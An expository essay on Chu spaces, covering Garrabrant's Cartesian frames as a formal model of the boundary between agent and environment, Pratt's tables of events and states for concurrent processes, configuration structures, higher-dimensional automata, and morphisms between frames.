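# Chu spaces as a formal language for the boundary between agent and environment

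## What Chu spaces and agent boundaries are

A Chu space is a table with a set of rows, a set of columns, and one value for each pair of a row and a column. Mathematicians devised it in the 1970s, and computer scientists began using it in the 1990s to describe processes whose parts run at the same time. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Chu spaces to model agents and called them Cartesian frames. In a Cartesian frame, the rows are the options of an agent (a person, a company, a program, or anything else that chooses) and the columns are the ways its environment could be. The table defines an agent boundary, which assigns each part of a situation to either the agent or its environment.

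### Why the boundary is a problem

Most theories of rational action take the boundary between agent and environment as given. The usual example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and nothing else passes between them. Since the agent doesn't know which environment it faces, it considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

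Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pixels on a screen, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Their other character, Emmy, is in the position of every real agent. She lives inside the world she wants to change, is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, can alter her own workings, and has no clearly defined inputs and outputs.

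AIXI cannot represent that position. It considers only environments that are computer programs, and no computer program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so none of those environments contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They examine the most direct repair, which uses one probability distribution for both actions and incoming signals, so the agent also predicts its own actions. They prove that even when the environment only repeats each action back, there are sequences of actions for which the repaired agent's predictions never settle on the right answer. They chose those sequences adversarially, though, and the agent might never produce one. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also removes the failure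 for deterministic environments.

Even choice is hard to define for an agent like Emmy. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five. The common way to value the ten is to compute her expected winnings given that she takes it. This requires dividing by the probability that she takes it, which is zero.

Which action looks best can depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are two copies of one program. If we draw the boundary around a single copy, the other copy's move belongs to the environment, and defecting looks best. If we draw it around both copies, the only options are "both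 cooperate" and "both defect", and cooperating is better. Demski and Garrabrant raise this case without settling which boundary is right. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reach cooperation differently. They predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat their own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose.

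Ordinary cases raise the same problem as identical copies. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take an example from Niels Bohr: a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could include all the layers or only the last few, and this choice changes quantities such as the best available policy. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. Their frame contains a boundary and three further commitments, about what counts as the source of an action, as a goal and as adaptation, but they leave its mathematical definition to later work. Garrabrant's tables, which predate the paper, supply a definition for the boundary but contain no goals.

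An agent can also be physically inside its world. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a finite patch of a much larger computation. It uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A patch's boundary is the set of outside cells that help determine the patch's next state. This definition is exact, but it gives every finite patch a boundary, whether or not anything in the patch resembles an agent. The paper mainly studies how an agent's limited size affects its learning, and picking one patch to study is enough for that purpose.

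### What a language for boundaries should do

Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, has two complaints about traditional models. They treat agent and environment as primitives with a simple, stable exchange of inputs and outputs, and they commit to one way of cutting the world into variables. A formal language that avoids both faults should be able to do at least this much:

- Compare different lines through one situation, as with the line around one copy of a program and the line around two.
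- Relate parts to wholes. A company is an agent for some purposes and its sales department is an agent for others, and the language should express how the department's options bear on the company's. (Subagent is the term for an agent whose influence on the world passes entirely through another agent's options.)
- Work at several levels of detail, so that a description in terms of profits and a description in terms of who phoned whom can be about the same company.

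Garrabrant also wanted to derive inputs, outputs and time from the table, whereas older models put them in by hand. His example is speech, where the speaker's output could be either the movement of the mouth or the words. A theory that starts from what the speaker can bring about has less need to choose between them, because the speaker can bring about both. The hope is that a slightly misplaced boundary then does less damage.

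### The definition, and a light switch

A Chu space over a set K is a triple (A, r, X), where A and X are sets and r is a function

r : A × X → K

that assigns a value in K to every pair (a, x) with a in A and x in X. The elements of A label the rows, the elements of X label the columns, and r(a, x) is the entry where row a meets column x. There are no further conditions. The sets may be infinite, although then nobody can draw the table.

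Take a room with one electric lamp. The switch is on or off, the power supply works or fails, and the room is lit or dark. So A = {on, off}, X = {works, fails} and K = {lit, dark}:

| | supply works | supply fails |
|---|---|---|
| **switch on** | lit | dark |
| **switch off** | dark | dark |

In symbols, r(on, works) = lit, and the other three pairs give dark. The table contains no probabilities or preferences, and it does not specify whether the supply failed before or after someone touched the switch.

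Read as a Cartesian frame, this is the situation of a person who controls the switch and has no influence over the supply. Now let the same person also run the generator that feeds the lamp. The line moves, and both choices fall on the agent's side:

| | the only environment option |
|---|---|
| **switch on, generator running** | lit |
| **switch on, generator stopped** | dark |
| **switch off, generator running** | dark |
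| **switch off, generator stopped** | dark |

A visitor who can touch neither device gets the reverse, a table with one row and four columns. The electricity company's table is the first table with its rows and columns swapped, so "works" and "fails" are the rows. All of these tables are Cartesian frames over the same two worlds, lit and dark, so one can ask exact questions about how they are related.

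*Lit* and *dark* are a rough description. A more detailed one has four worlds, one for each combination of switch and supply. Let W be the set of these four worlds, let V = {lit, dark}, and let p be the function from W to V that sends "on and working" to lit and the other three to dark. Applying p to every entry turns the detailed table into the rough one without changing the row or column labels. Garrabrant changes the level of detail this way, and p can be any function from detailed descriptions to rough ones. The generator table loses information in the process, because its four rows all differ in the detailed version but three of them are the same in the rough version.

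*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts Cartesian frames on the grounds that they divide agent from environment while keeping the agent embedded in the world. That seems a little generous if it is about a single frame, which separates the two sides as firmly as AIXI does. The difference is that a frame is one of many ways to divide W, a set of complete worlds that can be described without mentioning an agent. A frame also doesn't solve Emmy's problem with the ten-dollar bill, because it takes the set of options as given.

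### Two readings of one table

The older use of Chu spaces in computer science is to describe concurrent processes. A cook who boils the pasta and then chops the salad works sequentially, finishing one job before starting the other. Two cooks at separate counters work concurrently. Each job advances at its own pace, the two may overlap, and it may not matter which finishes first, or even be clear. Computers often work this way, for instance when two machines on a network serve customers at the same time.

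Pratt (2003), in *Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time*, begins from this everyday distinction and describes processes by tables. Each row is an event that can happen at most once. Each column is a state of the whole process, and the entry records how far the event has got in that state, with 0 for "not yet" and 1 for "has happened". Suppose that the lamp's switch starts in the off position and the supply starts dead, and that each can come on independently of the other:

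| | neither yet | switch only | power only | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the switch goes on** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **the power comes on** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the power could come on only after the switch, the "power only" column would disappear. An event structure is a set of events with rules like this about which must come first and which exclude each other. Pratt also uses a third value for an event in progress and a fourth for an event that some choice has cancelled, so K has two to four elements.

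The switch and the supply are both rows here. In the Cartesian frame they stood on opposite sides of the line, one as rows and the other as columns. The two readings compare as follows:

| | Concurrent process | Cartesian frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Row** | an event | an option of the agent |
| **Column** | a state of the whole process | an option of the environment |
| **Entry** | how far the event has got in that state | the world that results |
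| **K** | two to four values | a set W of worlds, often very large |

The size of K affects how much information a single entry carries. In the event table, an entry carries very little, so one has to read a whole column to learn the state of the process. In a Cartesian frame, an entry is a complete world at the chosen level of detail, and a column lists the worlds that the agent's options would lead to for one possible state of the environment. So although a theorem about Chu spaces holds under both readings, its meaning for events may not carry over to agents. One has to work out its meaning for agents separately, and that meaning may be uninteresting.

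An option can also be much bigger than a single action. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means pushing a button every day for five years, and all five years of pushing can be one row. A row can also be a conditional policy, such as "carry an umbrella if it rains and leave it at home otherwise". The standard table for a two-player game has the same layout, with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns, but its entries are payoffs instead of worlds. Replacing each world with a payoff for each side turns a Cartesian frame into a game. Garrabrant deliberately stops before that step because he is studying what an agent could do, not what it will or should do.

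The good fit between agents and Chu spaces may not prove much, because many other structures fit too. The mathematics wiki nLab, in *Chu spaces, simple examples*, gives another reading in which rows are objects, columns are attributes, and entries record which object has which attribute. Its page on the *Chu construction* shows how ordered sets, topological spaces and several kinds of algebra can all be represented as Chu spaces with only two values. Whether the format helps with agent boundaries depends on whether the operations on these tables, such as exchanging rows with columns or joining two tables into one, correspond to anything we want to know about agents.

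### Where the idea came from

The tables are older than either reading. Barr recalls in *The Chu Construction* that in 1975 he was looking for mathematical systems in which every object has a mirror image. He noticed a device of paired vector spaces in textbooks, and later traced it to George Mackey's thesis, published in 1945. He generalised it and gave the tedious checking to his student Po-Hsiang Chu, who needed a master's project. Chu's work appeared in 1979 as an appendix to Barr's book. Barr says nearly everyone, himself included, then forgot it until 1987, when Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, gave it a use. According to Pratt's announcement *Recent papers relevant to linear logic*, Barr later proposed the name "Chu space" in an email. The announcement also lists "Gates Accept Concurrent Behavior", the November 1993 paper in which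 Vineet Gupta and Pratt applied the idea to concurrency. Garrabrant began posting his series on October 23, 2020. MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) quotes his summary of it as "applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's", referring to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist known for a mathematics of cause and effect. MIRI's *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the twelve-post series was complete. A year later, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presented the theory to philosophers and mathematicians in *Cartesian Frames* (2021) as a calculus of the acts open to an agent, with possible uses in decision theory and formal epistemology.

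## Concurrent processes as tables of events and states

The event table came after several earlier models of concurrent processes. Each fails on some simple process, and these failures explain why the rows of the table are single events and why Pratt eventually put four values in K.

### From Petri nets to event structures

The oldest of these models is the Petri net, which Carl Adam Petri proposed in 1962. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token. Firing takes one token along each incoming arrow and puts one at the end of each outgoing arrow. In a net for the lamp, the transitions "the switch goes on" and "the power comes on" each have an input place holding one token. They share no place, so they can fire in either order or together. A third transition, "the lamp lights", needs a token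 from each.

Many different nets behave the same way, so Antoni Mazurkiewicz looked for a description of the behaviour alone. He wrote each run as a string of actions and declared certain pairs of actions independent. If a and b are independent, the strings ab and ba count as the same run. A Mazurkiewicz trace is the set of all strings that can be reached from a given string by repeatedly swapping adjacent independent actions.

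In this model two actions are either always independent or never independent. Pratt shows that this is a problem for a buffered channel, which stores bits between a sender and a receiver. Let T0 be the sending of a zero and R0 the receipt of one, and suppose the sender transmits two zeros. The first zero can't arrive before the sender transmits it, so R0 depends on T0. But the sender may transmit the second zero before or after the first one arrives, so R0 is also independent of T0, and no trace allows both.

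Partially ordered multisets, or pomsets, solve this by ordering events instead of actions. An event is a single occurrence of an action. The two transmissions become two events with the same label. The first receipt comes after one of them and has no fixed order relative to the other. But every event in a pomset happens, so a pomset cannot describe a process that does either b or c.

Event structures add choice. Mogens Nielsen, Gordon Plotkin and Glynn Winskel devised them as a link between Petri nets and the mathematics of programming languages. An event structure is a triple (E, ≤, #), where E is a set of events and:

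- ≤ is a partial order, the causal order. If a ≤ b, then b cannot happen before a.
- # is a symmetric relation, the conflict relation. If a # b, then at most one of a and b can happen. No event conflicts with itself.
- Conflict passes to later events: if a # b and b ≤ c, then a # c.

*Branching Space-Times and Parallel Processing* (Wroński 2012) gives a common version that also requires E to be countable and each event to have only finitely many events before it. Pratt requires neither condition.

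### An event structure as a table

A configuration of an event structure is a set of events that could be everything that has happened so far. It contains no two conflicting events, and if it contains an event, it also contains every event that comes before it.

Take the lamp again with four events. The switch goes on, the power comes on, and after both of these either the lamp lights or an old bulb blows without lighting. The last two events conflict. Four events have 16 subsets, and six of these are configurations. Writing each configuration as a column, with 1 for the events in it and 0 for the others, gives this table:

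| | nothing yet | switch only | power only | both on | lit | blown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the switch goes on** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **the power comes on** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **the lamp lights** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **the bulb blows** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is a Chu space over {0, 1}, and both the causal order and the conflicts can be recovered from it. One event comes before another in the causal order when the second has a 1 only in columns where the first does too. Two events conflict when they never have a 1 in the same column. This works because, for any event a, the set of all events up to and including a is a configuration. If two events x and y in that set conflicted, the rule that conflict passes to later events would give x # a, and then a # a, which the definition forbids.

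The table can also express conditions that an event structure cannot. In one of Pratt's examples, a vending machine releases a drink after either a dollar bill or four quarters, so the drink has two alternative causes. In another, a customer with one dollar can buy the candy or the pen, but needs a second dollar to have both. The table expresses these conditions by omitting the columns for forbidden states. According to Pratt's summary of his 1993 paper with Gupta, they represented processes as Boolean propositions, which amounts to allowing any set of columns. A given pair of events has four event structures but 16 possible sets of columns.

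### Two values cannot separate independence from interleaving

Pratt writes ab for "a, then b", a + b for "either a or b", and a ∥ b for "a and b independently". The process ab + ba, "a then b, or b then a", is an interleaving of a and b. Its events can come in either order but never overlap. With values 0 and 1, it has the same table as a ∥ b:

| | neither | a only | b only | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
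| **a** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference can change the result. Suppose a and b are deposits of $10 into an account that holds $100, and each deposit reads the balance, adds $10 and writes the result back. If they run one after the other, the account ends with $120. If they overlap, both may read $100 and write $110, and one deposit is lost. The table above has no state in which both deposits are under way, so it cannot represent whether the overlap is allowed.

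Pratt proves that, no matter how 0 and 1 are used, independence, interleaving and synchrony (where a and b happen at the same instant) cannot all have different tables. The proof assumes that each event has exactly one row and that a process contains no duplicate copies of an event. Each table needs the column "neither", since both events start out undone, and the column "both", since both eventually happen. All three processes treat a and b alike, so each table also contains either both of the columns "a only" and "b only" or neither of them. That leaves two possible tables for three processes. Synchrony naturally takes the one with two columns, so independence and interleaving have to share the one with four.

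The assumption about copies rules out a familiar workaround, which is to write the interleaving as ab + b′a′, with four events, and use labels to record that a and a′ are the same action. This version has five states, two of them final, one for each order. The final state therefore records which event came first, even where the order no longer matters. Pratt also wants to reserve labels for real repetitions, such as two transmissions of a zero.

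### A value for "in transition"

Pratt's remedy is a third value for an event that has started and has not finished. Write it as ½, with no suggestion that the event is halfway through. Two independent events now have 3 × 3 = 9 states:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

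The interleaving ab + ba has eight of these columns, all but column 5, where both events are under way. Deleting that one column now forbids the lost deposit.

The same value expresses limits on shared resources. In Pratt's example, three children take turns on two ponies, and each child's ride is an event. Of the 27 combinations of values, the shortage of ponies rules out only the state in which all three children are riding.

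The value ½ also makes running time meaningful. Suppose a step can change any number of events at once, but can move each one only from 0 to ½ or from ½ to 1. Then n independent events can finish in two steps, because they can all start together and stop together. If the events must happen one after another, they need at least n + 1 steps, even when each event starts just as the previous one stops. With only 0 and 1, this difference disappears, because a process can jump from its first state to its last regardless of the states in between.

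Asymmetric conflict also requires the third value. In this kind of conflict, b can no longer start once a has finished, but a may still follow b. Pratt represents this by removing the column where a is 1 and b is ½. Two values can express only symmetric conflict, in which a and b never both happen.

### Whether ordinary state models are enough

People who check software and hardware for errors mostly do so without tables of events and states. They model a system as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows, and check whether every reachable state satisfies some condition. One could therefore argue that practitioners don't have the problem the table solves.

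Pratt largely grants the point about verification, writing that the traditional view is enough for the current state of the art. His reply concerns two assumptions behind that view.

One assumption is fixed granularity, which holds that every system consists of atomic actions and that nobody can observe the middle of one. But companies keep source code secret, so a component that looks atomic to its user may have many smaller parts to the people who wrote it. If a is split into a₁ and a₂, independence permits the order a₁, b, a₂, but the interleaving ab + ba does not. The deposits went wrong in this way. A designer can prevent such overlaps by letting only one component run at a time. Pratt accepts that this is enough for correctness but objects that it can be a heavy burden on implementors and users.

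The other assumption is that a single observer can put all events in order. Pratt compares this observer to a supreme court that settles every dispute. Such a court may have too many cases or rule too late to be useful. One distributed system may also observe another and get results that no single observer could have obtained at the time. For such cases, Pratt proposes orthocurrence, an operation that combines two processes so that each observes the other.

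A verifier can answer the argument from granularity by replacing each long event with two short ones, its start and its end, and then using an ordinary graph, as Pratt acknowledges. Two bits, one for each short event, have four combinations, and "ended but never started" is impossible, which leaves exactly his three values. So the third value gives a shorter and tidier description of something that ordinary models can also express, once someone has decided to record starts and ends separately. The practitioners' objection seems right for a system whose atomic actions are known and settled. It is weaker when the level of detail is itself in question, as it usually is when one asks what belongs to an agent.

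### A value for "cancelled"

One vending machine lets the customer choose tea or coffee after inserting a coin, while a second selects the drink itself as the coin goes in. If a stands for the coin, b for tea and c for coffee, the first machine is a(b + c) and the second is ab + ac. Both allow the same two sequences, coin then tea and coin then coffee, and both have the same four states when the values are 0 and 1. Adding the value ½ gives both machines the same seven states.

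Pratt separates the machines with a different value, ×, for an event that some choice has ruled out. Leave ½ aside for a moment. The first machine has four states:

| a(b + c) | start | coin in | tea | coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a: coin** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **b: tea** | 0 | 0 | 1 | × |
| **c: coffee** | 0 | 0 | × | 1 |

The second has five:

| ab + ac | start | coin in, no coffee | tea | coin in, no tea | coffee |
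|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a: coin** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **b: tea** | 0 | 0 | 1 | × | × |
| **c: coffee** | 0 | × | × | 0 | 1 |

Only the first machine has a state in which the coin is in and both drinks are still available. Computer scientists could already tell the machines apart by bisimilarity, which requires each process to be able to match the other's moves at every step. The two machines are not bisimilar, because once the second has taken the coin, it can match only one of the first machine's two possible moves. Pratt wanted to show this difference in the table itself, without duplicating the coin event.

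Pratt's first definition of choice gave different results for a + (b + c) and (a + b) + c, so he adopted one from P. S. Thiagarajan, in which the rejected events are cancelled at the moment the chosen process starts. The tables above use this definition. Pratt's introduction describes ab + ac slightly differently, with states in which a drink is already ruled out but the coin is not yet in. Under either description, the second machine is never in a state where the coin is in and both drinks are still possible.

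The value × also helps to show when a process has finished, which matters when another process is waiting to start. With two values, a 0 may mean "not yet" or "never", and one has to search the whole table for later states to tell which. With ×, a process has finished when every entry in the current state's column is 1 or ×. But × marks a choice only if the choice prevents some event. A process that chooses early between "b then c" and "c then b" has the same table as one that chooses late, because both events happen either way.

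Using all four values together combines the distinctions. An event can move from 0 to ½ and then to 1, or from 0 to ×. It cannot move from ½ to ×, since an interrupted event may already have had effects; Pratt suggests a fifth value, "abort", for that case. The number of states in each version is:

| Process | 0, 1 | 0, ½, 1 | 0, 1, × | all four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a ∥ b** | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
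| **ab + ba** | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| **a(b + c)** | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| **ab + ac** | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

Garrabrant's method for changing the level of detail, which applies a function to every entry, can remove × but not ½. Turning every × into 0 makes two columns of the second vending machine identical, and merging them gives back the original two-valued table. Removing ½ requires deleting every column that contains it. No function on the entries does that, so "in transition" is more than a finer description of the same states.

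None of these tables records who chooses the drink, so the columns would be the same whether the customer or the machine did. Some event structures assign every event to one of two players, but Pratt's don't assign the choice to either.

### Configuration structures and unreachable states

In *Configuration Structures* (1995), van Glabbeek and Plotkin studied almost the same tables, approaching them through Petri nets. A configuration structure is a pair (E, C), where E is a set of events and C is any collection of subsets of E. Each subset in C is a state, given by the events that have happened. Up to relabelling, configuration structures are exactly the Chu spaces over {0, 1} with no repeated columns. Van Glabbeek and Plotkin credit Gupta and Pratt with the idea of using configuration structures in full generality.

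But they read the tables differently. They call a configuration reachable if the process can get there by adding one event at a time, passing only through other configurations. If a system performs finitely many actions in any finite time, its unreachable configurations arguably carry no information. In Gupta and Pratt's reading, these configurations may matter, for instance in describing causes.

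The smallest table that shows the difference has two events, a and b, and two columns, "neither" and "both". Pratt allows a process described by 0s and 1s to step from any state to any later one, so he reads this table as synchrony, with a and b happening together. Van Glabbeek and Plotkin's method for turning tables into Petri nets produces a deadlock instead, because a and b each wait for a token from the other and neither can ever fire.

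In Pratt's shopping example, buying both candy and a pen requires a second dollar. The translation into nets turns this condition into a place that holds one token, the first dollar, with arrows to "buy candy" and "buy pen" and an arrow from "second dollar arrives". In general, a condition that n events together require one of several others becomes a place with n − 1 tokens. Every transition also gets a private token so that it fires only once. Van Glabbeek and Plotkin prove that this translation works for every configuration structure whose configurations are finite and include the empty one.

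Like Pratt's two-valued tables, van Glabbeek and Plotkin's configurations can't always distinguish events that can happen together from events that must happen one at a time. They give an example of two Petri nets with transitions d and e. In one net, d and e use separate tokens and can fire together. In the other, both take the same token and put it back, so only one can fire at a time. Both nets have the configurations "neither", "d only", "e only" and "both". Pratt adds a value to his tables to record the difference, while van Glabbeek and Plotkin exclude nets in which a transition takes a token from a place and returns one to it. In the remaining nets, the configurations determine which events can happen together.

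*Configuration Structures, Event Structures and Petri Nets* (van Glabbeek and Plotkin, 2009), a longer version, replaces the causal order and the conflict relation with one enabling relation between sets of events. This relation handles cases such as three events of which any two can happen but never all three. The paper also includes an asymmetric case: e may follow d, but d may not follow e, and the two may not overlap. All four subsets of {d, e} are configurations, so the table is the same as for two fully independent events, whereas Pratt's three-valued table distinguishes the two cases.

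### Higher-dimensional automata

The third value has a geometric meaning, which Pratt found before he connected it with tables. Two events correspond to the two dimensions of a square. The corners are the states where neither event is under way, the edges are the states where one is, and the interior is the state where both are. The interleaving ab + ba is the square's outline, and a ∥ b is the outline together with the interior. Three events give a cube. The three children with two ponies give only its surface, because the interior is the state where all three ride at once. The surface has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which makes 26 states.

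A higher-dimensional automaton (HDA) is a set of such points, edges, squares and cubes that may share boundaries. An ordinary automaton is the special case with only points and edges. When Pratt first presented HDAs in 1991, Boris Trakhtenbrot asked how they related to event structures, and Pratt had no good answer. He later answered with a method he called sculpting, which starts from one large cube that has a dimension for each event and keeps only some of its cells. Each remaining cell is a column of 0s, ½s and 1s.

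Christian Johansen, a computer scientist then at the University of Oslo, described the same structure using sets of events. An early form appeared in *The Glory of the Past and Geometrical Concurrency* (2012), and the journal version is *ST-structures* (2016). A state in an ST-structure is a pair (S, T), where S contains the events that have started and T those that have terminated, so T is always a subset of S. In each state, an event gets the value 0 if it has not started, ½ if it has started but not terminated, and 1 if it has terminated. Assigning these values turns any ST-structure into a Chu space over three values. Such a Chu space can also be turned back into an ST-structure, provided that no column occurs twice.

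In *Sculptures in Concurrency*, Fahrenberg, Johansen and colleagues (2018) proved that these Chu spaces are not the same as the HDAs without cycles, as many people had assumed. One of their counterexamples starts with a filled square for a ∥ b and glues the corner "only a has happened" to the corner "only b has happened". The resulting shape has no cycle, but a path can follow one a-edge to the glued corner and leave along the other, so a happens twice. A table has only one row for a, and that row cannot go from 0 to 1 twice, so no table describes this automaton.

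Not every Chu space corresponds to an HDA, either. In an HDA, a cell comes with its whole boundary, so if an event is under way in some state, there must also be a state where it has not started and one where it has finished, with everything else unchanged. A Chu space may omit these states. Pratt's asymmetric conflict, for example, keeps the state where a and b are both under way but drops the one where a has finished and b is still under way. Sculptures correspond exactly to the tables that contain all such boundaries and in which every state can be reached from the start. Fahrenberg and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a given HDA is a sculpture.

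Writing down a table requires deciding which happenings count as the same event, much as writing down a Cartesian frame requires deciding what the agent's options are. An HDA does not require this decision, because it has no explicit events. Two edges on opposite sides of a filled square belong to the same event, but where there is no filled square, the HDA may not determine whether two edges do. Fahrenberg and colleagues show this with one version of the lopsided conflict. They carve the same HDA in two ways, one that treats two edges as a single event and one that treats them as different events, and nothing in the HDA favours either.

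### Recent work

Current research on these models is mostly about HDAs and configuration structures, and less about Chu spaces themselves. Much of it uses pomsets with interfaces, or ipomsets, which also record the events already running when a stretch of behaviour begins and those still running when it ends. *Presenting Interval Pomsets with Interfaces* (Amrane, Bazille and colleagues, 2024) builds ipomsets from two kinds of elementary pieces, those that start events and those that terminate them. *Higher-Dimensional Timed Automata for Real-Time Concurrency* (2024) uses the same pieces to translate an HDA into an ordinary automaton, which is a general form of the verifier's reply to Pratt. Each state of the automaton lists the running events, and each arrow starts or ends some of them.

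The standard definition of an HDA lists simultaneous events in a fixed order that corresponds to nothing in the process. As a result, a logical formula may hold for a ∥ b and fail for b ∥ a. Zouari (2026), in *Forgetting Event Order in Higher-Dimensional Automata*, gives a definition without this order and proves that it still records which events precede others and which overlap. The construction uses functions that assign Pratt's three values to events, marking each as not started, executing or terminated. A table of events and states does not have the flaw, because the order of its rows has no meaning.

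Other recent papers study when two processes should count as the same. *Hereditary History-Preserving Bisimilarity* (2025) uses configuration structures to examine a very strict criterion, under which two processes must match each other's moves both when performing events and when undoing them. *Bisimulations and Modal Logics for Higher Dimensional Automata* (2026) introduces several equivalences that lie between two established ones. So there is still no agreed standard for when two descriptions of a concurrent process are equivalent.

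## Maps between Chu spaces, equivalence and duality

Mathematicians compare Chu spaces using maps called morphisms, or Chu transforms, whose definition is the same whether the rows are events or options. Morphisms make it possible to define precisely when two frames describe the same situation and when one agent can do everything another can.

### The definition, checked on a driver

Let (A, E, ·) and (B, F, ⋆) be two Chu spaces with entries in the same set W. Here E and F are the sets of columns, a · e is the entry at row a and column e of the first table, and b ⋆ f is the entry at row b and column f of the second. A morphism from the first to the second is a pair of functions

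g : A → B and h : F → E

such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g sends rows of the first table to rows of the second, and h sends columns of the second to columns of the first. Given a row of the first table and a column of the second, one can look up an entry either by applying h to the column and looking in the first table, or by applying g to the row and looking in the second. The equation requires both entries to be the same world.

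Take a driver who has two roads to choose from, and then three, under three kinds of weather. The worlds are four ways the trip can turn out:

| | clear | rain | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **highway** | early | on time | stuck |
| **back road** | on time | late | late |

Then a toll road opens:

| | clear | rain | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **highway** | early | on time | stuck |
| **back road** | on time | late | late |
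| **toll road** | early | early | late |

Let g send each of the two old roads to itself, and let h send each kind of weather to itself. There are two rows in the first table and three columns in the second, so there are six equations to check:

| Road a | Weather f | a · h(f) | g(a) ⋆ f |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway | clear | early | early |
| highway | rain | on time | on time |
| highway | snow | stuck | stuck |
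| back road | clear | on time | on time |
| back road | rain | late | late |
| back road | snow | late | late |

All six equations hold, so (g, h) is a morphism. If g instead sent the back road to the toll road, with h unchanged, the fourth would fail, because in clear weather the back road gives "on time" and the toll road gives "early".

### Morphisms as crosswords

The two sides of the equation always agree, so one can write their common value in a grid with a row for each a in A and a column for each f in F. Pratt (2018) describes a morphism as this grid in the slides *The Duality of Time and Information in Concurrency and Branching Time*. The grid works like a crossword with two dictionaries, since every row must be a row of the second table and every column must be a column of the first. Any grid filled in this way gives a morphism.

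For the driver, the filled grid is the smaller table. The crossword is more useful for showing that no morphism goes the other way, from three roads to two. The grid for such a morphism would have a row for the toll road. Its columns would have to be columns of the larger table, so the toll road's row could contain only "early" and "late". But that row would also have to match a row of the smaller table, and both rows there contain "on time".

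Pratt's introductory page *Chu Spaces* points out that g alone determines the grid, and that the grid determines h if no two columns of the first table are the same. Likewise, h determines g if no two rows of the second table are the same. When there are duplicates, the only choice left is which of the identical rows or columns to use.

Garrabrant notes in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) that two large tables chosen at random usually have no morphism between them, and he knows of no efficient general method for checking whether one exists. A morphism from C to D followed by one from D to E gives a morphism from C to E. Each table has an identity morphism, which leaves every row and column in place. The Chu spaces over W and their morphisms therefore form a category, a collection of objects with maps that can be combined in this way.

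### What a morphism means for agents

The filled crossword is itself a Cartesian frame, with the first agent's options as rows and the second environment's options as columns. Each column also appears in the first agent's original frame, and each row also appears in the second environment's original frame. Garrabrant therefore describes a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of one frame play the game of another.

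He also reads a morphism from C to D more loosely, as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Whatever C's agent can do with an option a, D's agent can do with g(a). For example, if a keeps the driver from getting stuck whatever the weather, so does g(a), because every entry in the row of g(a) also occurs in the row of a.

*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a student deciding whether to stay up late studying for a test. Yesterday she could also have copied another student's answers for a guaranteed A+, but she decided against it, so today's table is yesterday's with one row removed. There is a morphism from today's table to yesterday's. If she now learns that her teacher is unusually demanding, the table loses a column, and there is a morphism from the table without this knowledge to the table with it. She has different advantages in the table where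 she can still cheat and the table where she knows about the teacher. No morphism connects these two tables in either direction, so they are incomparable in the ordering by strength.

Losing a column can make the agent worse off, though, if the agent was hoping for that column. For example, the demanding teacher may be the only one left when the student would have preferred the other. In a zero-sum game, removing columns can't make the agent worse off, because whatever helps the environment hurts the agent.

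A second difficulty appears when there are morphisms in both directions. Suppose that an agent and its environment reach a deal only if both offer a hand:

| | hand withheld | hand offered |
|---|---|---|
| **withhold hand** | no deal | no deal |
| **offer hand** | no deal | deal |

A smaller table has one row, one column and the single entry "no deal". One morphism from the large table to the small one sends both rows to the only row and the only column back to "hand withheld". Another, from the small table to the large one, sends the only row to "withhold hand" and both columns back to the only column. By the looser reading, each agent is therefore at least as strong as the other, yet the agent in the large table can sometimes make a deal and the agent in the small one never can. Garrabrant concludes that "stronger" mixes two ideas, having more options and facing fewer possible environments.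 Here the large table gives its agent more options but also allows more possible environments.

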